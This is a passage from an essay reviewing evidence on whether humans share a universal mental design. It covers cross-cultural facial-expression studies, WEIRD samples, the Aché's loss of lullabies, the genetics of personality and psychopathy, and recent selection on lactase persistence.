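| Happiness | 92% | 100% |
| Sadness | 79% | 53% |
| Fear | 80% (43% if surprise was an option) | 39% |
| Disgust | 81% | 22% |
| Anger | 84% | 6% |

The task was harder than Ekman and Friesen's, but that doesn't explain the result for anger. When asked to pick the angry person, 56% of the Trobrianders pointed to a gasping face with wide eyes and an open mouth, which Westerners take to show fear. In another group of 36, 69% chose it as the face of someone making a threat. Crivelli and colleagues then asked 58 other Trobrianders and 58 Spaniards of similar age which of four people was about to attack. Among the Trobrianders, 78% chose the gasping face, while the Spaniards most often chose the scowling face (47%).

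Suttie (2017) reports that defenders of universality have questioned how consistent these findings are. In *Reading emotions from faces in two indigenous societies*, Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues (2016) gave a similar task to 68 Trobriand children and adolescents, who matched smiles to happiness on only 58% of trials, compared with 100% in the other study. But the general result also holds elsewhere. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) describes two studies that found little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of Tanzania, who still hunt and gather much of their food.

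### Faces outside the experiment

All these studies used posed faces, so they don't show how people look when they actually feel something. Lisa Feldman Barrett, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the evidence on this question in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They found that emotions don't reliably produce their expected expressions, and that the expressions aren't specific to those emotions. For example, people scowl in only about 30% of the cases in which they are angry, and they also scowl when they are concentrating or have heard a bad joke.

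Suppose someone is angry 5% of the time, and scowls during 30% of that time and 5% of the rest. Then only about a quarter of their scowls happen when they are angry. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to read emotions from faces, but a lesser one for psychological unity, because much of the variation occurs within a single culture and even within one person. A shared mechanism could still control anger while facial expressions depend on who is watching and what the angry person wants.

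Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021). They trained a neural network to recognise 16 kinds of facial expression and applied it to six million videos from 144 countries. Other software identified the context, such as a wedding, a sports match or a firework display. About 70% of the pattern linking expressions to contexts was preserved across twelve regions of the world.

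The size of the sample makes coincidence very unlikely, but people who post videos online have also seen many other people's faces. The study therefore can't separate shared biology from shared media, as the visits to the Fore were meant to do. The network was also trained on the judgements of English speakers in India, so it could detect only the kinds of expression they had named.

Jeffrey Brooks, Cowen and colleagues dealt with part of this problem in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024). They asked 5,833 people in six countries to imitate expressions from photographs and to rate, in their own languages, what each expression meant. Using a neural network, they found 28 distinct dimensions of meaning, with strong evidence that 21 of them were shared across all six countries. The participants again had access to modern media, and the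 rating scale gave them the concepts in advance, as Ekman's stories did.

People born blind provide evidence that doesn't depend on isolation, because they can't have copied an expression by sight. The psychologist Jessica Tracy, whom Suttie quotes, found that they can produce the posture and expression of pride. For expressions that sighted people copy from one another, *Vocal communication across cultures* describes a compromise called dialect theory. In this theory, everyone starts with the same expressions, but each group develops its own style, like an accent, and people read their own group's style best.

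Overall, the evidence supports the view that people share an ability to tell pleasant from unpleasant expressions, and that some facial movements are probably unlearned. It no longer supports the claim that everyone recognises the same six emotions in the same six faces.

The Trobriand result, which looks most like a real difference in mental design, has other possible explanations. *Revisiting Darwin's comparisons between human and non-human primate facial signals* describes a threat display in macaques, chimpanzees and other primates that combines an open mouth with raised eyebrows and upper eyelids. Crivelli and colleagues cite an experiment in which Westerners took the gasping face for a threat when they knew that something had angered the person. Everyone may therefore be able to read the face either way, with local experience determining which reading comes first. If Trobriand children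 raised in Madrid read faces as other Spaniards do, that would show the difference is learned.

### Students and optical illusions

Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan, in *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), cited a survey of leading psychology journals in which 96% of research participants came from Western industrialised countries with 12% of the world's population. They called these people WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. After comparing them with other populations on tasks from visual perception to moral reasoning, they concluded that WEIRD people are often outliers and so a particularly poor basis for claims about humans in general. Bolhuis and colleagues argue that belief in a universal human nature has encouraged psychologists to treat Western students as representative.

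One striking example in the 2010 paper was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line with arrowheads pointing outwards looks shorter than an equal line with reversed arrowheads. In a study from the 1960s, American students saw the two lines as equal only when the one that looks shorter was about 20% longer than the other, while San foragers of the Kalahari saw almost no illusion. A popular explanation was that people who grow up among rectangular buildings learn to treat such angles as the corners of rooms. If so, the difference comes from an open programme, in which the same visual system adjusts to different surroundings.

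Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone argued in *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (2025) that upbringing does not cause the Müller-Lyer illusion. They pointed out that some animals also see it, that versions without straight lines or angles still work, and that children born blind see it soon after surgery gives them sight. They also found inconsistencies in the older cross-cultural data.

The criticism of samples is therefore strongest as a limit on what researchers can infer. They can't conclude that a trait is universal from a result in American students, or that the minds of Americans and foragers have different designs from a difference in their results.

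### A people without lullabies

Dance is on Brown's list, but Singh and Hill (2025), in *Loss of dance and infant-directed song among the Northern Aché*, report that the Northern Aché of Paraguay, who traditionally lived by hunting and gathering, are an exception. In 122 months of fieldwork between 1977 and 2020, Kim Hill and other researchers never saw them dance, or sing to a baby. Apart from hymns learned from missionaries, adults sang alone and in a limited style. Men sang mostly about hunting and women about dead relatives, according to ASU News' *New research suggests lullabies and dancing are not universal* (2025).

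Hill is unlikely to have missed these behaviours, because the fieldwork was long and the behaviours are frequent and hard to hide. Manvir Singh, the lead author, also had no reason to favour the result, since his earlier research had supported the view that dance and lullabies are universal.

The Northern Aché probably lost dance and lullabies. Their close relatives, the Southern Aché, dance together. Nautilus' *This Plaintive Song Is from a Land Without Lullabies* mentions genetic evidence which suggests that the Northern Aché may be related to earlier farming communities whose other descendants dance and sing lullabies. The Northern Aché had also lost shamanism, farming and the ability to make fire, so they carried burning sticks from camp to camp. Singh and Hill suspect that these skills disappeared when the population shrank. In a small group, a custom dies out if the few people who know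 it die before they teach it. Dance and lullabies may instead have disappeared later, when the Aché moved to reservations and also gave up their puberty ceremonies.

The finding refutes the claim that dance and lullabies are absolute universals of behaviour, but humans may still have evolved mechanisms for them, as Singh himself says. Aché parents calm their babies with playful speech, funny faces and laughter, so they have the wish to soothe a child even though they don't sing lullabies.

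But the finding does narrow the possible mechanisms. If parents had an innate programme for singing to babies that required no learning, they would have started again without a teacher. Either the mechanism needs examples to learn from, or the singing is an invention that happens to suit babies everywhere. Playing recorded lullabies to Aché babies would show whether they relax without having heard one before, but not whether natural selection had favoured that response.

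### Can any result count against a shared design?

In all these cases, a defender of psychological unity can say that the variation is only on the surface and the underlying mechanism is the same. Bolhuis and colleagues object that evolutionary psychologists can reconcile a universal mind with any diversity of behaviour by supposing that different circumstances trigger different strategies. They add that the more behaviour varies, the less of it an evolved structure seems to explain. If uniform behaviour supports a shared mechanism and variable behaviour supports a flexible shared mechanism, no observation could count against a shared mechanism.

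Tooby and Cosmides reply that cultural explanations also assume a mechanism, usually a general one for learning, and so should make predictions. If that mechanism let people learn any custom as easily as its opposite, they say, differences between cultures should be random with respect to evolutionary hypotheses. Women should raid villages to capture husbands in about as many societies as men raid them to capture wives, and parents should guard their sons' virginity as often as their daughters'.

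They are right that both sides should make predictions, but their version of the cultural theory is too easy to refute. In every society, women bear the children and men are on average stronger. People with only a general ability to learn could notice these facts and arrive at similar customs everywhere, so the absence of female raiding parties doesn't by itself show that a specialised mechanism exists.

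In the same paper, Tooby and Cosmides also show how a hypothesis can be revised after contrary evidence. They were commenting on a survey of partner preferences by the psychologist David Buss, which found that a high value on chastity was far from universal. They proposed that men prefer women with less sexual experience than the local average. That average will fall where women compete hard for husbands, because they will signal inexperience, and rise where women can support themselves, because they can ignore the preference. Although the revision came after the data, it can be tested, because it predicts a relationship between women's economic independence and their sexual behaviour that another survey could fail to find.

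In *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Psychology Offers a Rapprochement to Cultural Psychology*, Saad (2020) defends evolutionary psychology with several independent kinds of evidence. He argues that boys and girls have partly innate preferences for different toys, citing similar preferences in infants and young monkeys. He also cites girls with a hormonal condition that exposes them to unusually high levels of male hormones before birth, who prefer more masculine toys than other girls do. Any of these results could have contradicted his claim, so they are a real test of it. His evidence on men's preference for women with narrow waists is a weaker test, because he attributes exceptions in places where food is scarce to an adaptive response. Those exceptions support his theory only if it predicted in advance where they would occur.

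Claims about particular mechanisms can fail, as the strong version of the theory of facial expressions largely has. The general claim that humans share a mental design is harder to refute, but we would have strong evidence against it if people raised in the same conditions from infancy still differed in that design according to their genetic ancestry.

### Other ways for a trait to become universal

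A trait can occur in every society without a genetic mechanism dedicated to it. Brown gives two ways this happens, besides the nature of the mind itself.

Some universals arise because people everywhere face the same physical facts. Most people in every society are right-handed, so customs that favour one hand favour the right. Anyone who looks closely into another person's eye sees a small reflection of themselves, which is why so many unrelated languages name the pupil after a little person. People need only be able to notice and name things to produce such universals. This explanation works best when the fact is obvious and the solution simple.

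Useful inventions also spread. Tools, fire and cooking seem to date from the earliest human populations, whose descendants took them around the world. Bastian's critics had made a similar objection to his elementary ideas. Shared descent is hard to rule out even for isolated peoples, because their ancestors may have had the custom before they became isolated. As the Aché show, an invention can also disappear wherever people stop teaching it.

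The psychologist Cecilia Heyes extends this explanation from customs to the mind. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argues that several distinctively human mental mechanisms, including language, imitation and the ability to understand what others are thinking, come from cultural rather than genetic evolution. In her view, children have a modest genetic inheritance, including greater sociability, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and powerful general learning abilities. They then build the specialised mechanisms through contact with people who already have them.

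She uses reading as her model. Skilled readers have a brain region that specialises in written words, and they recognise words quickly and effortlessly, much as they recognise faces. But writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so natural selection can't have built a mechanism for reading. A mental mechanism can therefore be complex and specialised without being a genetic adaptation.

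Shea (2012), in *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation*, provides a theoretical basis for views of this kind. In his first example, a hummingbird's bill grows to fit the flowers it feeds on before the bird has touched one, so the information about the flower's shape must come from genes that selection favoured in earlier generations. A person who learns from others how to process a food also benefits from information that no individual could gather in one lifetime, but that information comes from culture. Shea points out that natural selection acts on the finished ability, however it develops. An ability can thus be an adaptation even if people have to learn it, and calling it "innate" or "not innate" hides where the information came from.

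If Heyes is right, the recombination argument doesn't apply to these mechanisms. Recombination breaks up sets of genes, but a child can learn a whole skill from one teacher, or different parts of it from different people. A learned mechanism could be universal because every society passes it on, or it could differ between societies. The recombination argument would still apply to the starter kit.

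The evidence is mixed on Heyes's view that people learn to understand minds partly through conversation. In Nicaragua, deaf people began to create a new sign language in the late 1970s, when schools first brought them together. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that adults from the first group of signers did worse than younger signers on tests of understanding another person's false belief. The first group improved after they learned more signs for mental states. This fits Heyes's view, although language may only have helped them use an ability they already had.

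The same community's language is harder for her to explain, because its children turned rudimentary gestures into a language with a grammar nobody had taught them. Deaf children who grow up without any sign language also invent gestures and put them in a consistent order. These children still have people to communicate with, and their gestures fall well short of a full language, but they show that children contribute some of the structure of language themselves.

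## Heritable personality differences: noise or alternative strategies

People in the same society, and even in the same family, differ in temperament, and part of that difference is genetic. If natural selection produced these differences as alternative strategies, humans might have several mental designs, but if the differences are side effects or errors, they are compatible with a single design.

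Psychologists usually describe personality using five broad traits, the Big Five. These are extraversion (being sociable and assertive), agreeableness (compassion and trust), conscientiousness (being organised and responsible), neuroticism (anxiety and changeable moods) and openness to experience (curiosity and imagination).

### How much of personality is genetic

The oldest estimates come from twins. Identical twins have the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If both kinds of twin have equally similar upbringings, and the effects of genes simply add up, heritability is

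2(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins. Correlations of 0.45 and 0.25, for example, give a heritability of 40%.

*Personality Genomics* (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025) reports that the heritability of personality traits is usually 30–60%, and that growing up in the same home makes people hardly any more alike in personality. *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality* (Fieder and Huber, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of more than 100,000 people that estimated heritability at about 40%.

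Twin data don't quite fit the formula, because identical twins are often more than twice as similar as fraternal twins. If the correlations are 0.45 for identical twins and 0.15 for fraternal twins, the formula gives a heritability of 60%, but heritability can't exceed the correlation between identical twins. The gap may be this large because the effects of some alleles depend on other alleles, or because twins compare themselves with each other when they fill in questionnaires.

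A genome-wide association study looks directly for alleles that are more common in people who score high on a trait. The largest one on personality, *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026), combined 46 groups of participants, with 611,037 to 1.14 million people for each trait, and identified 1,260 variants. Common variants together explained 4.8% to 9.3% of the differences in each trait, and somewhat more where the questionnaires had typical reliability.

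Each variant has a tiny effect. In a preprint of the same study, *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study*, Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues (2025) report a median effect of 0.009 standard deviations per copy for the variants associated with extraversion. One copy would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 50.35th, and moving someone by one standard deviation would take about 110 copies. The researchers estimate the effective number of common variants at about 16,000 for each trait.

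Upbringing probably does not explain these associations. Chance determines which of a parent's two alleles a child receives, so comparing siblings works like a randomised experiment, and such comparisons gave much the same results. But most participants had European ancestry, so the estimates may not apply to other populations.

### When would a difference count as a strategy?

Tooby and Cosmides expected most heritable personality differences to be by-products or noise, and they set three conditions for calling one a strategy. First, several traits must vary together. Second, the combination must make sense as a solution to some problem, as it would if strong people were aggressive and weak people restrained. Third, the strategy must become less successful as it becomes more common, and the proportion at which it stabilizes must roughly match the proportion found in the population.

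For the third condition, Tooby and Cosmides wanted evidence that the two types affect each other's success and that this effect leads to a stable balance. A plausible story is easy to invent but isn't enough. For example, impulsive people might do well when there are enough prudent people to rescue them, and prudent people might do well when someone pushes them into a profitable risk. In 1990, Tooby and Cosmides knew of no personality trait that met all three conditions.

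The genomic results make it less likely that combinations of the Big Five are strategies. Schwaba and colleagues found an average genetic correlation of only 0.19 between the five traits, ignoring sign, and 82% of the genomic regions they identified were associated with just one trait. A strategy could still lie within a single trait, since extraversion, for example, combines sociability, assertiveness and energy. But traits can also vary together without serving a function. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a mutation affecting endorphins, which could shift several traits at once because endorphins take part in many mental processes.

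Tooby and Cosmides also described how a useful difference can be heritable even though the mechanism behind it is the same in everyone, which they call reactive heritability. Suppose all humans have a mechanism that makes them more aggressive when aggression is likely to succeed. Strong people will then be more aggressive than weak people, and aggressiveness will be heritable because strength is. The effect may be modest, though. If strength explains 9% of the differences in aggressiveness, and genes explain 60% of the differences in strength, then genes acting through strength explain only about 5% of the differences in aggressiveness. For a larger effect, the mechanism would have to respond to several heritable traits, such as health and attractiveness as well as strength.

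### The case for adaptive differences

The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson replied in 1994 that adaptive genetic differences in behaviour are common within other species, so psychologists should expect some in humans. He argued that selection can produce genetic specialists and flexible individuals in the same population. Tooby and Cosmides could accept this where one or a few genes make the difference, so they and Wilson disagreed mostly about how common such cases are.

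The philosopher David Buller went further in *Adapting Minds* (2005) and rejected the idea of a universal human nature. He argued that selection can preserve psychological differences within a population, and that a species is a historical lineage whose members belong to it by descent and need not share any essential trait. The second point is correct, but it doesn't refute psychological unity, which is a claim about how common certain mechanisms are. A mechanism can be nearly universal without being part of the definition of a human.

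Evolutionary psychologists mostly answered Buller's other arguments. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *What about David Buller's book, Adapting Minds?* collects replies on detecting cheats, violence against stepchildren, jealousy and choice of partner, but none on human nature. Egeland (2022), in *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science*, lists whether there is one human nature or several among the field's unresolved fundamental disagreements.

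The psychologist Daniel Nettle proposed in 2006 that each of the Big Five personality traits involves a trade-off. As Fieder and Huber summarise his view, extraversion brings more partners and exploration but also more danger, neuroticism makes people vigilant but also stressed, and openness encourages creativity but also strange beliefs.

A trade-off preserves heritable variation only if the best amount of a trait changes with the place, the time or what other people are doing. Otherwise, if too little fear is dangerous and too much is exhausting, selection favours a middle amount, and the population should gradually lose its heritable differences. Lars Penke, Jaap Denissen and Geoffrey Miller developed this idea in 2007, arguing that balancing selection maintains differences in personality, mainly because people face different social environments. They thought harmful mutations better explained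 differences in intelligence. In their 2007 reply to commentators, they called their account an "initial working model".

### What each process would leave in the genome

Three processes could maintain genetic variation in personality, and each should leave a different pattern.

An allele with frequency p and effect a contributes 2p(1 − p)a² to the variance of a trait. In the simplest model of a population of constant size, about 90% of the variance from neutral alleles comes from sites in the genome where the rarer allele has a frequency above 5%. If the variation is neutral, common variants should therefore explain most of the heritability.

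Under mutation–selection balance, new harmful mutations replace those that selection removes, so more of the variation should come from rare alleles. An allele with a frequency of 0.1% contributes about 1/250 as much variance as one with the same effect at 50%, so rare alleles must be very numerous or have large effects to explain much of the variation.

Many harmful alleles are also recessive, so they do most of their harm in people with two copies. If such an allele has a frequency of 0.1%, a child of unrelated parents has a one-in-a-million chance of inheriting two copies, while a child of first cousins has a chance of about one in 16,000. If mutation–selection balance maintains the variation in personality, people whose parents were related should therefore tend to have the traits that selection has opposed.

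Balancing selection keeps alleles at intermediate frequencies. Arslan and Penke (2014), in *Evolutionary Genetics*, give the example of the side-blotched lizard, in which one gene with three alleles determines a male's throat colour and mating tactics. Orange-throated males take mates from blue-throated males, yellow-throated males get past the orange ones by imitating females, and blue-throated males guard their mates closely. The rarest type tends to become more common in the next generation. For humans, Arslan and Penke suggest that adventurous people may keep leaving an island while occasional visitors bring back alleles for openness.

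| Process | Alleles that should matter most | Expected effect of having related parents |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral drift | common ones | little or none |
| Mutation–selection balance | rare, mildly harmful ones | a shift towards traits that selection has opposed |
| Balancing selection | common ones, some with larger effects | usually no consistent shift |

### What the tests found

Verweij, Yang and colleagues (2012), in *Maintenance of genetic variation in human personality*, tested these predictions in more than 8,000 people, using a questionnaire that measures four traits, including novelty seeking and harm avoidance. Common variants explained on average 7.2% of the differences between people, about a quarter of the 30% heritability that the team took from family studies. People with more closely related parents also tended to have less socially desirable scores on three of the four traits.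 Verweij and colleagues concluded that mutation–selection balance was the best explanation.

Fieder and Huber repeated the second test in about 7,800 people from a long-running study in Wisconsin. They measured how much of each person's genome consisted of long stretches where both copies were identical, which indicates that the parents shared ancestors. People with more of these stretches scored lower on openness and, less consistently, on agreeableness and conscientiousness. The results for extraversion and neuroticism were not significant after correction for the number of tests.

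Even the strongest of these associations, with openness, accounts for less than 0.2% of the differences between people. It could also have a social cause. Families that value familiar surroundings may stay in one district for generations, marry local people who are distant relatives, and bring up their children to be less open. Comparing siblings would deal with this problem, because they have the same parents but differ by chance in how many such stretches of DNA they inherit.

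The gap between the heritability explained by common variants and total heritability is weaker evidence for mutation–selection balance than it seemed in 2012. Schwaba and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. The genetic studies largely miss rare variants, count only additive effects, and often rely on short, unreliable questionnaires. Only the first reason favours mutation–selection balance, and researchers have hardly begun to study rare variants in personality.

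In the large genomic study, Schwaba and colleagues found that variants associated with personality were concentrated near genes that are active in neurons and have unusually few mutations that cut a protein short. Such mutations are probably rare because selection removes them. They take this concentration as a sign of selection against new variants and say that it appears inconsistent with balancing selection. But these genes have many functions in the brain, so selection may be removing mutations because they disrupt development, regardless of their effect on personality.

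Studies of reproduction fit balancing selection somewhat better. Fieder and Huber describe two American samples in which more extraverted, more open and less neurotic people had larger families. If that had always been true, selection should have pushed everyone in the same direction. But in a small-scale farming and foraging society, the relationship between personality and number of children depended on sex and local circumstances. *Heritability and Fitness Correlates of Personality in the Ache* found that extraverted men in this Paraguayan population had more children than other men, but no other trait predicted the number of children for either sex. The sample was small, so the study could easily have missed moderate effects.

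In *The evolutionary genetics of personality revisited*, Penke and Markus Jokela still favoured balancing selection as the explanation for heritable personality differences. Later genomic evidence points more towards harmful mutations, although it doesn't exclude balancing selection on some variants. Neutral drift alone doesn't easily explain why the relevant variants are concentrated near genes that selection protects. All three processes can operate together, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

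### Psychopathy as a strategy or a disorder

Psychopathy is the most discussed candidate for a heritable human strategy. It combines a lack of remorse and empathy with deceit, manipulation and impulsive, often criminal behaviour. Researchers in prisons usually measure it with Robert Hare's checklist, which has 20 items worth up to two points each. In North America, a total of 30 or more counts as psychopathy. Perhaps 1% of adults would reach that score.

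The psychologist Linda Mealey proposed in *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy* (1995) that there are two types of sociopath. Primary sociopaths have a genotype that disposes them to cheat, and frequency-dependent selection keeps them rare. Secondary sociopaths turn to cheating because they are at a disadvantage in honest competition. The second type follows an ordinary conditional strategy, so only the first would count against a universal design.

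Cheating pays best when most people are trusting, and it pays less as cheats become common and others grow wary. If the first cheats have an advantage g, and the advantage falls in proportion to their share x of the population, it is

g − kx

and the balance lies at x = g/k. Suppose the first cheats have 5% more children than other people. For the balance to lie at 1%, an increase from no cheats to one person in a hundred must cancel the whole advantage. That is a steep response. In bands of fifty people it would mean one cheat for every two bands, so people would have to learn caution from gossip or from strangers as well as from their own companions.

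The rival account is that psychopathy is a disorder in which mutations or early injury have damaged the mechanisms for fear, guilt or empathy. It predicts that psychopaths show signs of disturbed development and, in ancestral conditions, had fewer children than other people. Mealey's account predicts that psychopaths develop normally and, once their share of the population has reached equilibrium, have about as many children as other people.

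The evidence mostly counts against the idea that psychopathy results from general damage during development. Martin Lalumière, Grant Harris and Marnie Rice reported in 2001 that psychopathic offenders had fewer signs of early developmental problems and more symmetrical bodies than other violent offenders. Left-handedness is somewhat more common after disturbances in early brain development, but when Lesleigh Pullman and colleagues (2021) combined 16 studies of handedness, they found no excess of left-handed or mixed-handed people among psychopaths. Handedness is a crude sign, however, and a fault could affect one emotional mechanism without disturbing the rest of development.

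Shuyang Yao and colleagues (2014) found in Swedish population registers that convicted criminals had more children than other people, and had them with more partners. But most criminals are not psychopaths, and reproductive success in a modern welfare state is weak evidence about ancestral conditions, in which a cheat's children might have died without their father's help or his victims might have killed him. The result is evidence against the idea that antisocial behaviour always reduces reproduction, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is an adaptation.

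Genetic studies give little support to a separate type. Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) estimated from seven-year-old twins that genes account for 67% of the difference between extremely callous children and the average, but a disorder can be just as heritable as a strategy. Jorim Tielbeek and colleagues (2022) searched the genomes of about 85,000 people for variants associated with antisocial behaviour and found one region with a clear association. Common variants together explained about 8% of the differences. Schwaba and colleagues describe a larger study of a broader trait, poor self-regulation, that found 579 variants with small effects. Studies of this size should have detected any single common variant with a large effect on antisocial behaviour.

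Psychopathy scores also seem to vary continuously. John Edens and colleagues (2006) looked for a natural break between psychopaths and other offenders and found none, although an earlier study had reported one. Without a break or a switch, Mealey's primary type looks more like the far end of several ordinary dimensions, such as fearlessness and callousness. This doesn't settle whether selection ever favoured people at that end. Many small genetic effects can together trigger a switch that everyone carries, as in the simulated males whose courtship depended on a threshold, but such a switch would normally divide people into distinct groups.

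### Different settings or different designs

Universalists reply to Wilson, Buller and their successors that heritable personality differences are differences in the settings of shared mechanisms. One objection is that thousands of genes affect personality, and recombination is supposed to break up differences that depend on as few as fifty.

But recombination destroys a design only if most mixtures of its genes fail to work. Suppose that 10,000 variants affect extraversion equally and independently, and that each has a frequency of 50%. The average person then has 10,000 of the 20,000 possible alleles that raise extraversion, and almost everyone has between 9,790 and 10,210. Every child gets a new mixture, and every mixture gives a working mind at some point on the scale. If two rival designs differed at fifty genes, almost every mixture of them would fail. A difference of degree can therefore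 involve any number of genes, but an alternative design can't depend on many scattered ones.

The universalists are right that heritability alone doesn't show that people have different mental designs. All the genomic results on personality so far fit differences of degree within a single design. But this doesn't show that the differences are noise. Selection could maintain a range of personalities because boldness helps in some circumstances and caution in others, and Tooby and Cosmides allowed for selection on quantities such as the threshold for anger. Their prediction that most of the variation is useless is a separate claim, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

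The distinction is also hard to apply at the extremes, because a mechanism that never responds looks the same as a missing one. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) tested this in psychopathy by scanning the brains of psychopathic offenders as they watched films of hands touching lovingly, painfully or in rejection. Brain regions associated with sharing another person's feelings responded less in the offenders than in other men. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. This suggests that the offenders had the mechanism but did not use it spontaneously. The group was small. The study is also better evidence for a shared capacity to represent feelings than to care about them, because a brain response is not the same as concern for the other person.

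## Natural selection in the last ten thousand years

Recombination keeps a design uniform only among people whose ancestors interbred. Two populations that stopped interbreeding could in principle evolve different minds, as two species can, with a new mechanism universal in one population and missing from the other. Whether this has happened in humans depends on how long populations have been separated and how selection has changed them in that time.

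### How long and how completely populations separated

The oldest split among living people is between the ancestors of the Khoe-San, the traditional foragers and herders of southern Africa, and the ancestors of everyone else. In *Southern African ancient genomes estimate modern human divergence to 350,000 to 260,000 years ago* (2017), Carina Schlebusch and colleagues dated it to between 260,000 and 350,000 years ago, using the genome of a boy who lived near the South African coast about 2,000 years ago. In *A weakly structured stem for human origins in Africa* (2023), Aaron Ragsdale and colleagues fitted models in which the ancestral populations exchanged migrants for hundreds of thousands of years. In these models, the earliest split among present-day populations is only 120,000 to 135,000 years old.

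Most other population splits are more recent. The geneticist David Reich told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview (*David Reich*, 2026) that Europeans and East Asians descend from a single population that lived 40,000 to 50,000 years ago.

An allele with a 1% advantage takes about 2,000 generations to replace its rivals, which leaves time for roughly one replacement in 45,000 years, or six in succession in 300,000 years. That is too few to build a mechanism that needs fifty genes one replacement at a time. But several alleles can spread at once, and stronger selection spreads them faster, so time alone doesn't rule out some new mechanisms since the oldest split between human populations.

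Interbreeding makes it much less likely that populations have evolved different complex mental mechanisms. If two populations had versions of a mechanism that differed at fifty genes, recombination would scramble the two sets among the later descendants of mixed couples, and hardly any would have a working version. Schlebusch and colleagues estimated that every present-day Khoe-San group has between 9% and 30% of its ancestry from a later mixture with East African and Eurasian people. Millions of South Africans descend from Khoe-San, European, Asian and other African ancestors who began to mix more than three centuries ago, and nobody has found a basic mental ability that these descendants lack.

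In a related test from 2014, Reich and his colleagues examined about 30,000 African Americans, whose ancestry is on average about 80% West African, and looked for places in the genome where that share was unusually high or low. Alleles that worked badly in the mixed population should have become rarer, shifting the share at those places, but the researchers found no such shifts. The test could detect only strong effects, because selection had only a handful of generations to act. Reich estimated that even an effect of 2% per generation would have added up to only about 10%.

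### Two genes for brain size

In 2005, Bruce Lahn's laboratory in Chicago reported what looked like recent selection on the human brain, based on two genes, microcephalin and ASPM. A child with two broken copies of either gene has an abnormally small brain.

Patrick Evans and colleagues, in *Microcephalin, a Gene Regulating Brain Size, Continues to Evolve Adaptively in Humans*, described a variant that seemed to be about 37,000 years old and already made up about 70% of copies of the gene worldwide. Nitzan Mekel-Bobrov and colleagues, in *Ongoing Adaptive Evolution of ASPM, a Brain Size Determinant in Homo sapiens*, dated a common variant of ASPM to about 5,800 years ago. Both variants were less common in sub-Saharan Africa than in Europe, so some readers took them as evidence that populations had diverged in mental ability.

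The variants did not predict ability. Roger Woods and colleagues (2006) measured the brains of about 120 people and found no link between either variant and brain volume. Mekel-Bobrov and colleagues tested their own idea in 2007 on 2,393 people and found no consistent association with intelligence scores. The psychologist J. Philippe Rushton, who believed in inherited racial differences in intelligence, also looked for a link in 2007 and found none. That year, Fuli Yu and colleagues compared ASPM with many other parts of the genome and found that its pattern of variation was not unusual, which weakened the evidence for selection.

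A gene can be essential to a normal brain even if its common variants make no measurable difference to brain size. The original inference had seemed natural because damage to these genes drastically affects the brain.

### The claim that evolution had accelerated

The anthropologist John Hawks, with Gregory Cochran, Henry Harpending and two others, made a much broader claim in *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution* (2007). They relied on recombination, which gradually breaks up the DNA around a new allele. An allele that is common but still sits in a long unbroken stretch of DNA must have spread quickly, and selection is the most likely reason.

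Nineteen years later, Hawks looked back on this work in *How human evolution has been speeding up*. The team had found hundreds of such alleles from the last 40,000 years in people of European, African and East Asian ancestry, and estimated that selection had affected roughly one gene in seven. This rate could not have been normal, because if selection had been so widespread for 100,000 years, hundreds of new alleles would have reached fixation, each leaving a wide region of the genome with little variation. Such regions are very rare.

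Hawks and his colleagues gave two reasons for the acceleration. People had moved into new climates and then taken up farming, which changed their food, diseases and societies. Their numbers had also grown more than a hundredfold, and a larger population produces proportionally more new mutations, some of them useful.

In *The 10,000 Year Explosion* (2009), Cochran and Harpending argued that recent selection had changed temperament as well as digestion and resistance to disease. Kaj Sotala later used the book on LessWrong to argue for psychological diversity. But Cochran and Harpending conceded that new complex adaptations, which need many coordinated genetic changes, had not had time to form. In their view, quick evolution mostly adjusts, exaggerates or disables what is already there. Dog breeds, for example, differ greatly in behaviour after a short period of selection, yet their behaviour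 is largely built from that of wolves.

Given their concession, they disagreed with Tooby and Cosmides less than the book's title suggests. Both sides accepted that humans share a set of complex mechanisms. They differed over how far selection had changed the settings of those mechanisms, and whether those changes varied from place to place.

### Milk as an example of fast selection

The best-known case of fast recent selection is the ability to digest milk as an adult. Babies make lactase, an enzyme that breaks down the sugar in milk, but most mammals largely stop making it after weaning. In many Europeans, a one-letter DNA change near the lactase gene keeps it active for life. Other changes do the same in some African and Middle Eastern populations. Hawks points out that this selection did not happen where dairy animals were unimportant to the diet.

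Richard Evershed and colleagues (2022), in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, report that the European variant first appears in ancient DNA from about 4700 BC, several thousand years after people began using milk. It was still rare 3,500 years later. Joachim Burger and colleagues (2020) tested 14 people who died in a battle in northern Germany around 1200 BC, and only about 7% of their copies of the gene carried the variant. They estimated that the variant gave an advantage of 6%. Because one copy is enough for the trait, an advantage of that size would raise the variant's frequency from 7% to 60% in about 75 generations, or less than 2,000 years.

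Researchers disagree about when this selection ended. Burger and colleagues concluded that it continued during the last 3,000 years. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, infer that it was strong until about 100 generations ago and then faded.

Selection for lactase persistence was about as fast as selection on a human gene gets, and it only kept an existing gene switched on into adulthood. The enzyme, the cells that make it and the gut that absorbs the resulting sugars were already there.

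### Fifteen thousand ancient genomes

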